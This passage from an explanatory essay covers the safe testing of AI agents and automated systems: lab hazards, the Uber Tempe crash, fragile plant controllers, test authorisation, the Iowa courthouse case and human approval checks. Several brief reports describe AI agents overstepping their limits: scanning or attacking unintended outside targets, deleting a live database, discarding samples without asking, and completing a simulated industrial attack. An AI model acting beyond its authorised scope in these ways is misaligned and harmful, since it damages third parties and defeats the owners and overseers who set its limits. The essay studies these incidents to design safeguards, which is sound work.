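Outsiders can't yet check the details of MHS because its specification isn't public. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't explain how MHS verifies an agent's identity, restricts its permissions or records its commands. European law may soon require some of these details. TNW reports that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers AI-based safety functions, and suggests that a file limiting a robot arm's speed could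 itself count as a regulated safety component.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot arm usually makes it safer, but many chemical processes need continuous control. Suppose a reaction gives off heat, so an agent adds the reagent slowly while the flask is stirred and cooled. An emergency stop that cuts all power also cuts the cooling, while the reagent already in the flask keeps reacting.

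If the flask holds 0.5 moles of unreacted reagent, and each mole releases 100 kilojoules, the reaction can still release 50 kilojoules. For half a kilogram of liquid that needs 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree, the temperature rise without any heat loss is

$$\Delta T=\frac{50}{0.5\times 2}=50\,^{\circ}\text{C}.$$

A mixture at 20°C would reach 70°C, which is above the boiling point of several common solvents. If the stirrer stops, unreacted reagent can also collect in one place and react all at once when stirring resumes. The stop button should therefore halt the arm and the flow of reagent but leave the cooling, stirring and ventilation running.

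Other laboratory equipment needs similar planning.

| Equipment | What a simple power cut can do | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Arm holding an open tube | The gripper may open and drop it | Use a gripper that stays closed without power, with a tray underneath |
| Centrifuge | The rotor keeps spinning for some time | Keep the lid locked until it has stopped |
| Biosafety cabinet, whose airflow keeps microbes away from the worker | The airflow stops and microbes may drift out | Keep the fan on backup power while someone closes the containers |
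| Freezer or incubator | Samples warm up or die | Keep it on a separate circuit with its own alarm |

After a spill of infectious material, the safest response may be for everyone to leave and let the ventilation clear the air. If the agent tries to clean up the spill, it can spread the material.

Agents also add hazards because they choose the steps. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) built AutoLabs, which turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid handler and calculates how much of each substance to use. They say the reliability of such agents is under-examined. An arithmetic error could double the amount of a reagent, and the machine would still dispense it.

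A list of approved actions helps only partly, because an approved action can still be wrong for the situation. The News International's *AI electron microscope* describes an assistant at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that can use only approved microscope controls. When it first tried to make a 3D image, it changed the scan direction instead of tilting the sample, and the researchers had to explain the difference. In chemistry, adding acid and adding water may both be approved, but pouring water into concentrated acid can make it boil and spatter.

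The most dependable safeguard is to limit what the machine can reach. If two chemicals are dangerous together, the team shouldn't load both at once, and it should load only as much of each as the experiment needs. The same applies to waste, because an agent that discards a failed sample may mix it with something left by an earlier run. In one Carnegie Mellon experiment, the agent threw away a plate with poor results and started another without asking. This was harmless, but it wouldn't have been if the sample had been irreplaceable.

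Laboratories can also test in stages, starting with coloured water, which shows spills and wrong volumes, then using harmless chemicals or microbes, and only then small amounts of the real material. A successful small test doesn't prove that a larger one is safe. When a team scales a reaction up from 10 millilitres to 10 litres in a container of the same shape, each millilitre has only a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat.

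## How are tests run on public roads and in working plants?

Some systems are too large or too varied to test properly in a laboratory. No company can build a full copy of a city, and a copy of a power station leaves out decades of undocumented repairs. Some failures are so rare that they appear only after months of ordinary use. Developers therefore test self-driving cars on public roads, and security testers sometimes examine factories and power stations while they are running.

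### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, compares self-driving cars with air bags. Manufacturers can test air bags in a laboratory because they can list the temperatures and impacts an air bag must withstand. Nobody can list every condition a self-driving car will face, so developers need road tests. But road tests alone can't show that a car is safe enough to release, because fatal crashes are too rare.

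In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no worse. If *F* is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers, *F* is 0.0000000109. A claim with 95% confidence requires so many miles that these cars would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

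$$(1-F)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

Human drivers would be expected to kill about three people over 275 million miles, so equally dangerous cars would be unlikely to drive that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

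Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would support the same claim about injuries. Injuries are therefore a useful early warning, although a car that rarely injures anyone could still have a rare, deadly fault.

The calculation counts every mile as equally informative and does not account for changes to the car. But a software update can remove old faults or add new ones, so the earlier miles may be weak evidence about the updated car.

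A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers have other evidence before road testing starts, and the contributor prefers to ask how much the road miles add to it. That question is more realistic, and good earlier evidence could reduce the distance needed. But the answer depends on how much one trusts that evidence, and a simulation can omit hazards its designers overlooked. The contributor still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing overconfident claims.

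Fleets have also grown since 2016. By late 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so 275 million miles is now achievable. But the taxis were carrying paying customers for many of the miles driven so far, so much of the evidence came after they were in service.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

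Uber's software was driving a modified Volvo at about 44 miles per hour when the car's sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

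The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay, during which the car neither braked nor warned the operator. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at less than 25 miles per hour if it had braked as soon as it recognised the danger, with the faster brake response that Uber allowed after the crash.

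The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency brake, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands when they conflicted with the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the companies made the two systems work together within nine months of the crash, which suggests they could have done so before it.

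The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it nearly always works.

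This operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if every trip was a full loop. Average human drivers would have had a better than 99% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. The record was therefore almost worthless as evidence about the risk of deaths, but operators could easily have concluded from it that they didn't need to watch the road.

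Uber banned operators from using phones and filmed them, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule in less than a year. A few months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in that field. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

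When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car and limited speed to 25 miles per hour. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera may matter more than the second operator, since both operators can get bored at the same time.

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She broke an obvious rule, but Uber had chosen to rely on her attention as the main protection against a fatal crash.

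### What trial organisers must do

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate driving. At the time of the crash, Arizona required little more than a person, inside or outside the car, who could direct it if necessary. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, though California alone had issued test permits to 62. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the reports, and that Arizona have experts review each plan before allowing a test.

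Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports help identify dangerous cars, but only after they crash. Checks before a test depend largely on the state. California requires a permit, $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, and a trained test driver who can take over. Tests without a driver require a separate permit. Arizona, which put its rules into statute in 2021, relies mainly on a company's written statement that its driverless cars meet the legal requirements.

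In Britain, a company can test a self-driving car on any public road without a special permit, as long as the car is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, in the car or elsewhere, is ready to take control. That person has the same legal duties as any other driver. Under a government code of practice, organisers should train operators, keep them alert, record data from the car, and talk to road authorities and the emergency services. They should also prepare a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the trial is safe enough, and publish a short version. The code isn't law, but ignoring it could count against a company in court.

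The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds permits for passenger services with no driver. If a service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority has to agree to the permit. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The British code covers several of Uber's failings, but some of Uber's own policies covered them too. Uber's ban on phones did little because managers rarely checked whether operators obeyed it. A regulator should therefore ask for records showing how often operators looked away and what the company did about it.

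### Have other road users consented?

Bystanders to a road trial have not consented to it, any more than bystanders to an online test have. People who use a road accept some risk from strangers, including learner drivers, but consent to a test requires information and a real chance to refuse. Herzberg had no reason to know that the approaching car would wait a second before reacting to an emergency, and residents can't avoid every street where a company runs tests.

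A state can accept a limited risk on the public's behalf, as it does when it lets learners drive. This is reasonable if the tests could prevent many deaths later and if someone independent reviews the plan, sets conditions, can stop the trial and makes sure victims are compensated. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests, but only eight days after a test car killed a pedestrian, and nobody at the state had reviewed the plan beforehand.

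Organisers can also reduce the risk before they expose the public to it. In shadow mode, a person drives while the software only records what it would have done. This reveals many bad decisions safely, but not what would have happened if the car had carried them out. Early trials can then run at low speeds during quiet hours, with marked cars and a telephone number for complaints.

### How an office test can move machinery

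Industrial plants use small computers called controllers to run equipment such as valves and motors. Security testers often begin by finding out which machines are on a network. In a ping sweep, they send a short message to every address and see which ones reply. Office computers normally handle this without trouble, but some industrial controllers don't, because their makers never expected unfamiliar traffic.

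Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the industrial guide that NIST publishes as SP 800-82, describe three accidents:

- During a ping sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, one arm came out of standby and swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of reach.
- A ping sweep meant only to list the machines at a chip factory froze a production system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers make chips.
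- Consultants testing a gas company's office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls. The control system locked up, and the company couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

These accidents date from 2005 or earlier. Many newer controllers are sturdier, but plants often keep equipment for decades. In 2006 operators had to shut down a reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama after controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed. Later tests showed that the controllers crashed under heavy network traffic. The plant had duplicate controllers in case one failed, but both were on the same network.

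This means a stray AI agent can do damage even if it has little skill and isn't attempting an attack. In one of the Irregular incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 outside targets. If one of them had been a fragile controller, the scan alone could have stopped a pump.

### Testing a plant without breaking it

The safest way for testers to start is to study a copy of the network's traffic without sending anything to the controllers. Stouffer and colleagues point out that this passive monitoring may miss some changes to the system. It also can't show how a controller would respond to an attack.

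To test without touching the live plant, testers need a replica of its control system, ideally with spare controllers of the same model and software version. In 1999 a gasoline pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, and the fuel caught fire, killing three people. The control system was performing so badly that staff could not see the problem developing or react to it. Investigators recommended a separate offline system for trying out changes before making them on the live one. A replica of the controls still leaves out most of the plant, so it won't reveal faults such as a valve that sticks in cold weather.

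Testers can examine the real equipment during a planned shutdown, with motors disconnected and pipes emptied. The plant has to schedule this and may lose production, and testers learn little from a stopped plant about how it behaves at full load. Restarting also needs care. In 2008, a software update on one computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reset some data when the computer restarted. The safety system responded to the missing data as if cooling water had fallen, and shut the plant down for 48 hours. At NASA, a security patch and restart on equipment controlling a large oven led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The restart had also disabled an alarm, so nobody noticed for three and a half hours.

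Plants also need a manual fallback, such as hand-operated valves and gauges that work without a computer. Staff should rehearse getting to them before the test, because a valve twenty minutes away is no help if a tank will overflow in ten. Mechanical devices such as pressure-relief valves need no operator, and testers should keep them and the plant's separate safety system out of the test's scope.

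An engineer who knows the plant should be present throughout the test and have the power to stop it. A security tester may notice that a machine has stopped responding without knowing, as the engineer would, that it was cooling something. CPNI's *Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems*, a British good-practice guide, recommends that testers and plant staff work together for the whole assessment, partly so that staff can fix weaknesses as the testers find them.

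### Destroying a generator on purpose

Researchers sometimes need to know whether an attack could cause physical damage, and a test that avoids all damage can't fully show this. In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used computer commands to destroy a large diesel generator in a project called Aurora, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The generator shook, threw off parts and filled the air with smoke. The test showed officials that an attacker could wreck heavy machinery through its controls, which many engineers had doubted.

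The researchers had obtained the 27-ton machine for the test and ran it on the laboratory's own site, away from the public supply, so destroying it left no customers without power. They also knew which machine they were attacking and which commands they would send, unlike a team that gives an AI agent a goal and waits to see what it tries.

Breaking one generator doesn't show how many others would break, since generators and their protective equipment differ. Knowledge of the method is also harder to contain than debris. In 2014 the department mistakenly released hundreds of pages about the project in response to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

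### AI agents in simulated plants

Researchers now test AI agents on simulated industrial networks, where a successful attack damages nothing. Britain's AISI first adapted public hacking puzzles, then began building its own cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the puzzles were too simple and rarely included defenders' monitoring tools. The institute's own ranges have more realistic networks, several operating systems and defensive software.

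The Cooling Tower test simulates an attack on an industrial control system. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos was the first leading model to complete it, in about three of ten attempts. This is a second-hand account, and with so few attempts the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Newer models may also do better. Even so, three complete attacks show that a model can carry out this kind of attack in a simulation without a person choosing each step.

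Tests on a simulated plant don't show that an agent could damage a real cooling system. A simulated plant responds only as its designers programmed it to. A real one may have relief valves, unusual wiring and operators who notice a strange noise and switch to manual control, so an agent can successfully send a harmful command without causing physical harm.

The simulation can also underestimate the danger. If an agent scans the network clumsily and gains no access, the simulation records only a failed attack. In a plant with old controllers, the same scan might stop a pump or swing a robotic arm. Researchers could test this by connecting real, aging controllers to a simulated plant and recording what breaks during both failed and successful attacks.

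## Who can authorise a dangerous test, and what must the authorisation say?

Researchers who connect old controllers to a simulated plant may break the controllers, so they first need the owner's permission. This permission is called operational authority. It must be explicit, come from someone entitled to give it, and specify which actions are allowed, on which systems, and at what times.

People easily confuse authorisation with three other things a study may need. Technical access is the ability to operate a system, for example because the team has the password. Participants' consent covers only what happens to the participants. Ethics approval means a board has accepted how the study treats people.

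Suppose a university team wants volunteers to watch an AI agent run a water pump, to see whether they notice its mistakes. The pump belongs to the university's maintenance department. The team can have any three of the four and still lack the other one:

- **No operational authority.** A technician once gave the team the password, the board has approved the study and every volunteer has signed, but nobody has asked the maintenance department. The team would be running someone else's pump.
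- **No technical access.** Everyone has agreed, but the password doesn't work. The team has to ask for a new one, because permission to run the pump doesn't include permission to break into its controller.
- **No consent.** One volunteer arrives late and sits down without reading the form. The department can lend its pump but can't consent on her behalf.
- **No ethics approval.** The department and the volunteers have all said yes, but the board hasn't seen the plan.

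Approval from someone without authority over the system doesn't count. In *Agents of Chaos*, a red teamer who did not own the agent confirmed that it should wipe its email set-up, and the owner had to repair the damage.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. Two employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, did the work on site. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) describes the documents behind the test: a service order, rules of engagement, and a signed letter to show to the police. The rules listed the Dallas County Courthouse as a target and allowed lock-picking. They also prohibited forcing doors open and tampering with alarms, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired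 to Test Their Security* (2020). The court administration did not want local police to know about the test.

Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the two men entered the courthouse, set off the alarm and waited. Officers read the letter, phoned an official who had signed it, and told the testers they could go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He objected that the building belonged to the county rather than the courts, and had both men arrested. They spent about 20 hours in jail.

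The sheriff was right about the building, because Iowa's counties own and protect their courthouses and provide space for the state courts (Associated Press, 2019). A law firm that the courts hired to investigate concluded that the courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they ran. Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The testers may therefore have carried a genuine letter from officials who had no power to permit the entry.

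Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the company hadn't known that ownership of the courthouses was divided. But *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary by the Iowa Legislative Services Agency, records that the courts told Coalfire in 2015, before an earlier test, that they did not control the courthouses. The courts may not have repeated this in 2019.

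The contract was also unclear about what the courts had permitted. In their court filing, the testers interpret "during the day and evening" as allowing entry between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to the legislative summary, however, tests outside business hours required court approval, and there is no known request for it. Court officials had expected the testers to pick locks only on secure rooms that the courts controlled. Coalfire had written the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it.

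The sheriff filed a complaint accusing the men of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Trespass charges replaced it in October 2019, and prosecutors dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000, as their lawyer announced in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. De Mercurio and Wynn's *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) presents the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. Jailing them may well have been unfair, but the settlement doesn't decide whether the courts could authorise the entry, and no judge ruled on that question.

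A month after the arrests, Iowa's chief justice barred testers from breaking in or entering after hours. He also required that a lawyer review every contract and that the court administrator personally approve it after consulting sheriffs and others. Raccoon Valley Radio reports that contracts must now also state precisely what testers may and may not do.

The consultation and the clearer contracts are sensible, but the ban on night-time entry makes tests less realistic, because burglars work at night. De Mercurio and Wynn argue that the restrictions leave weaknesses undiscovered. The courts could have kept the test realistic by asking the sheriff for permission and having him not tell the deputies on duty.

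AI evaluators can make the same mistake when a company rents its servers or a hospital leases its robot. The customer can log in but may not have the right to let anyone attack the equipment. Before a test, the evaluator should ask who owns it, who operates it, who is responsible for its security and who else depends on it. If these are different people, the evaluator may need more than one signature.

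### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written terms of a security test. NIST (2008) defines them as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before the test starts. They should list the targets, the permitted techniques, the testing hours, the people to contact and the events that end the test.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) treats writing these rules as part of planning. It recommends that an organisation specify in its testing policy who may approve a test and who may carry it out. The rules can forbid particular tools or restrict them to certain hours, and testers can stop just before an action that would cause damage. Testers usually keep written logs during the test. If an attack might shut down a live system or expose personal data, the guide suggests considering a test on a similar system that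 is not in use and contains invented data.

The guide also tells testers to verify that every public internet address on their target list belongs to the client, which takes a few minutes with public ownership records. But this check covers only the addresses on the list, and in the Irregular incidents the models attacked companies that nobody had meant to test. When an agent can choose its own targets, the software should repeat the check each time the agent tries a new address.

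ISACA's *Planning for Information Security Testing* adds that the rules should suit the organisation's tolerance for risk. If nobody has ever tested an industrial control system, for example, it would be prudent to look for weaknesses and fix them before attempting a full attack.

An agent may treat anything the rules don't mention as allowed, whereas a human tester can use common sense or phone the client if unsure. The evaluator should therefore put the boundaries in the agent's instructions, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do, and enforce them with controls the agent can't change.

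### Unauthorised access in American and British law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits several kinds of access that are "without authorization" or exceed it. These offences also require a particular state of mind, according to the official text on GovInfo. One covers people who intentionally access a non-public government computer, and another covers people who act "knowingly and with intent to defraud". The broadest covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorisation.

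In *Cybercrime's Scope*, a 2003 law review article, Orin Kerr noted that the Act doesn't define access and found the meaning of authorisation even less clear. The Supreme Court settled part of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, which his department's rules forbade. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database for his work.

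By the same reasoning, an agent that uses its own login to run a pump too fast may break the rules of engagement without breaking this part of the Act. If it then enters another company's computer, the login gives it no such protection.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind prosecutors who enforce state law, such as those in the Iowa case, and it doesn't stop a victim from suing.

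Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 states the principle behind the Iowa dispute more directly. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is, so a letter from the wrong official would authorise nothing. But the offence requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised, so a tester who honestly relied on the letter would have a good defence. The Act also covers people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

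### Who answers for an agent nobody told to break in?

These laws apply to people and companies, not to AI agents. Suppose a tester lets an agent attack one rented server, and it breaks into a stranger's server instead. The tester started the agent but did not choose the stranger's server or expect the agent to leave the permitted scope, so a criminal case against him looks weak.

The case against the tester would be stronger if the same agent had gone outside its scope the day before and he had restarted it unchanged. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that he intended the access and, in Britain, that he knew it was unauthorised. Under British law, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. This rule would help the prosecutor against someone who wanted the agent to break in somewhere and let it choose the victim, but not against someone who wanted no break-in.

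A civil claim is more promising because carelessness can be enough. The owner of the damaged server could argue that a reasonable evaluator would have closed the internet connection or watched the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small claim about bad advice is a weak precedent for a break-in, but it suggests that blaming the agent would be a poor defence for a company.

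No court seems to have decided whether a person who starts an agent legally "accesses" every computer the agent reaches. It is also unclear how much warning an evaluator must have had before a court would call it reckless to continue, and how the model's developer, the evaluator and the firm that built the test environment should share the cost. In 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that used customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. That dispute concerns who can authorise an agent, but it is a poor guide to accidents because the agent was doing what its maker intended.

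Contracts can settle some of this in advance by naming who pays for damage. But a contract binds only the parties that signed it, so a stranger who is harmed can still sue any of those parties.

### A complete authorisation for a pump test

The following authorisation is for an imaginary test in a university laboratory. A pump moves water between two tanks, and the researchers want to know whether false messages can persuade an AI agent to damage the pump.

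| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Owner | The Department of Civil Engineering owns the rig. Its written safety policy lets Ruth Pargeter, the laboratory manager, authorise tests on it. |
| Tester | Martin Heald, research engineer. He may not pass this permission to another person. |
| Agent | One copy of the model version, instructions and tools listed in the appendix. Any change requires a new authorisation. |
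| Equipment | Pump P1, its controller, valve V1 and the sensors on the rig, all on an isolated network. Nothing else. |
| Permitted actions | Read the sensors, start and stop P1, set its speed, open and close V1. |
| Forbidden actions | Change the controller's software, alarms or limits. Use any other device, account or network. Start other agents. Delete logs. Restart P1 after an emergency stop. |
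| Limits | Speed: at most 1,500 revolutions per minute. Pressure: at most 3 bar. Supply tank: at least 30% full. V1 closed while P1 runs: at most two minutes. The controller enforces all four, and the agent cannot change them. |
| People and materials | Cold water only. Nobody inside the barrier while P1 has power. |
| Time window | Tuesday 3 November 2026, 10:00 to 15:00. |
| Person who can stop the test | Colin Abbey, rig technician. He stays beside the power switch and needs nobody's agreement to use it. If he leaves the room, the pump stops. |
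| Stop conditions | A measured value goes beyond a limit. The pump casing exceeds 40°C. Water escapes the tray. A sensor sends nothing for two seconds. Someone crosses the barrier. The agent attempts a forbidden action, even unsuccessfully. |
| Expiry | 15:00 that day or the first stop condition, whichever comes first. Heald then cancels the agent's login, and any further test needs a new authorisation. |
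| Signatures | Pargeter, Heald and Abbey, before the test starts. |

The researchers expect the agent to request dangerous settings, so if it requests 2,000 revolutions per minute and the controller blocks the request, that counts as a result and the test continues. If the pump reaches 2,000, the controller has failed and the test must stop.

Somebody should be able to explain every number in the document. The two-minute limit, for example, exists because a pump that pushes against a closed valve heats the water trapped inside it. If the pump puts 500 watts into 2 kilograms of water, and a kilogram needs 4,186 joules to warm by one degree, the rise in two minutes is at most

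$$\Delta T=\frac{500\times 120}{2\times 4{,}186}\approx 7^{\circ}\text{C}.$$

Water starting at 20°C would reach 27°C, well below the 40°C stop condition. If the controller failed to enforce the limit, the water would take more than five minutes to reach 40°C, which gives Abbey time to act. He might have much less time if the pump ran dry, because the water also cools and lubricates the pump's seal. The limit on the tank level therefore has to work automatically.

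The document names Abbey rather than "the technician on duty" for a similar reason. If Abbey is ill on 3 November, everyone can see that the test can't go ahead until Pargeter signs a new version.

### An agent cannot have more authority than its tester

Pargeter can permit only what the department allows her to permit, and Heald can pass on only what he has received. If each *A* is a set of permitted actions, then

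$$A_{\text{agent}}\subseteq A_{\text{tester}}\subseteq A_{\text{owner}}.$$

Heald may run the pump at up to 1,500 revolutions per minute. He can therefore limit the agent to 1,200 but can't authorise it to use 2,000, even if the controller would accept the command. His permission ends at 15:00, so he can't authorise the agent to run the pump until 16:00. If the agent finds the password for the building's main water pump, it can access that pump but still isn't authorised to use it.

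The Iowa testers had the same problem, but it started with their employer's client, the court administration. If the administration could not permit entry to the county's part of the building, Coalfire could not permit it either, however carefully it instructed its employees.

This rule is easy to break in software, because developers often let an agent use an account with more rights than its task requires. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the incident to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work. An agent should have its own account, with only the rights listed in its authorisation, and the account should expire when the authorisation does. Another agent can't grant extra rights by approving a request, because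 it has no authority of its own to give.

### Permission for a single action

Pargeter's signature can't tell anyone whether it is safe to start the pump at 11:42. That depends on the water level and the valve at that moment. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, surveys research on how a system can decide, just before a machine moves, whether to allow the action a model has proposed. None of the research areas he covers deals with the whole decision. His framework combines them, and for the pump it would work roughly like this:

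1. **Proposal.** The agent asks to raise the speed from 900 to 1,200 revolutions per minute.
2. **Evidence about the state.** Separate software checks that the sensor readings are recent, plausible and consistent with one another.
3. **Feasibility.** It calculates whether the pump can reach that speed without exceeding the pressure limit.
4. **Constraints.** It checks the action against the authorisation, including the equipment, the limits and the time window.
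5. **Fallback.** If a check fails, the software does something safer. It can choose a lower speed, refuse, stop the pump or ask a person.
6. **Record.** It saves the proposal, the readings, the results of the checks and the decision, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

The action goes ahead only if every required check passes. A model's confidence in its proposal doesn't count as evidence, because the model can be confident and wrong.

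Or is particularly concerned about what he calls silent failures, in which a machine acts on a false picture of its surroundings while everything appears to work. One way to prevent them is to allow an action only if it would be safe in every state that fits the evidence. Let *U* be the set of those states, and write each constraint *k* as a number *c* that is zero or less when the action *a* is safe in state *s*. The rule is then

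$$\max_{s\in U}\ \max_{k}\ c_k(a,s)\le 0.$$

Suppose the sensor shows that the supply tank is 35% full but could be wrong by 10 percentage points. The true level might be only 25%. For the 30% minimum, *c* is 30 minus the level, so its worst-case value is 30 − 25 = 5. Because that is above zero, the software does not start the pump, even though the reading is above the minimum.

Or gives a similar example with a warehouse robot. It moves at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react, slows by 1.6 metres per second each second, and needs a margin of 0.2 metres. It therefore needs

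$$1.2\times 0.25+\frac{1.2^2}{2\times 1.6}+0.2=0.95\text{ m}$$

to stop. If something blocks its view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of free space, the system should not allow the movement at that speed. It could still let the robot continue at 1 metre per second, which requires about 0.76 metres.

The review is by Or, who founded and runs the company STATE16. It does not test the framework, so it is unclear how often such a system would make the wrong decision. The checks also depend on the quality of the evidence. If two sensors share a faulty power supply, for example, they may agree and both be wrong.

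### How reliable is human approval?

The obvious safeguard for an irreversible action is to ask a person first. Wang and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined ask users to approve individual actions while the agent works. They argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what the user wants, and because an attacker who can fool one language model may also fool a second one that checks it. However, the adoption figures are little evidence of how well user approval works.

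Wang and colleagues criticise current approval systems. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests, and users start clicking "OK" without reading them. Some choose "always allow", which permits future actions they haven't seen. Even a well-timed alert often fails, as it did in the HAT-Lab study.

The paper compares this with browser security and says that people click through more than 90% of warnings about a site's security certificate. That figure seems too high as a general rule. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's 2013 study of real browser use found that people clicked through 70% of such warnings in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, but the gap suggests that careless approval is partly a design problem.

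Approval can also be too slow. In pilot projects with Anthropic's hardware standard, Claude's requests for confirmation left some experiments idle all night. With a moving robot, even a five-second delay is a problem. A robot that keeps moving at 1.2 metres per second travels six metres while someone decides. If it stops to wait, somebody may have walked into the aisle since the person deciding last saw it. An approval should therefore apply to one exact command and expire if the relevant readings change.

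The best way to get careful decisions from approvers is to ask for fewer of them. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and only three are irreversible, a person should review those three. Each request should state what the action would do, why nobody could undo it and how recent the evidence is. The approver also needs the knowledge to judge the request and the authority to refuse it. A team can measure how careful approvers are by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the system will not carry out even if someone approves it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures.

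For the worst outcomes, a team can require approval from two people. If each misses a dangerous request 20% of the time and they judge independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the second person simply copies the first one's approval half the time, the rate is

$$0.2\times(0.5+0.5\times 0.2)=0.12,$$

or 12%, three times as high. The reviewers should therefore answer separately, without seeing each other's decisions. If possible, they should also use different evidence, because two careful people looking at the same false reading can both approve a disaster. A second reviewer adds delay too, so this method suits actions that can safely wait.

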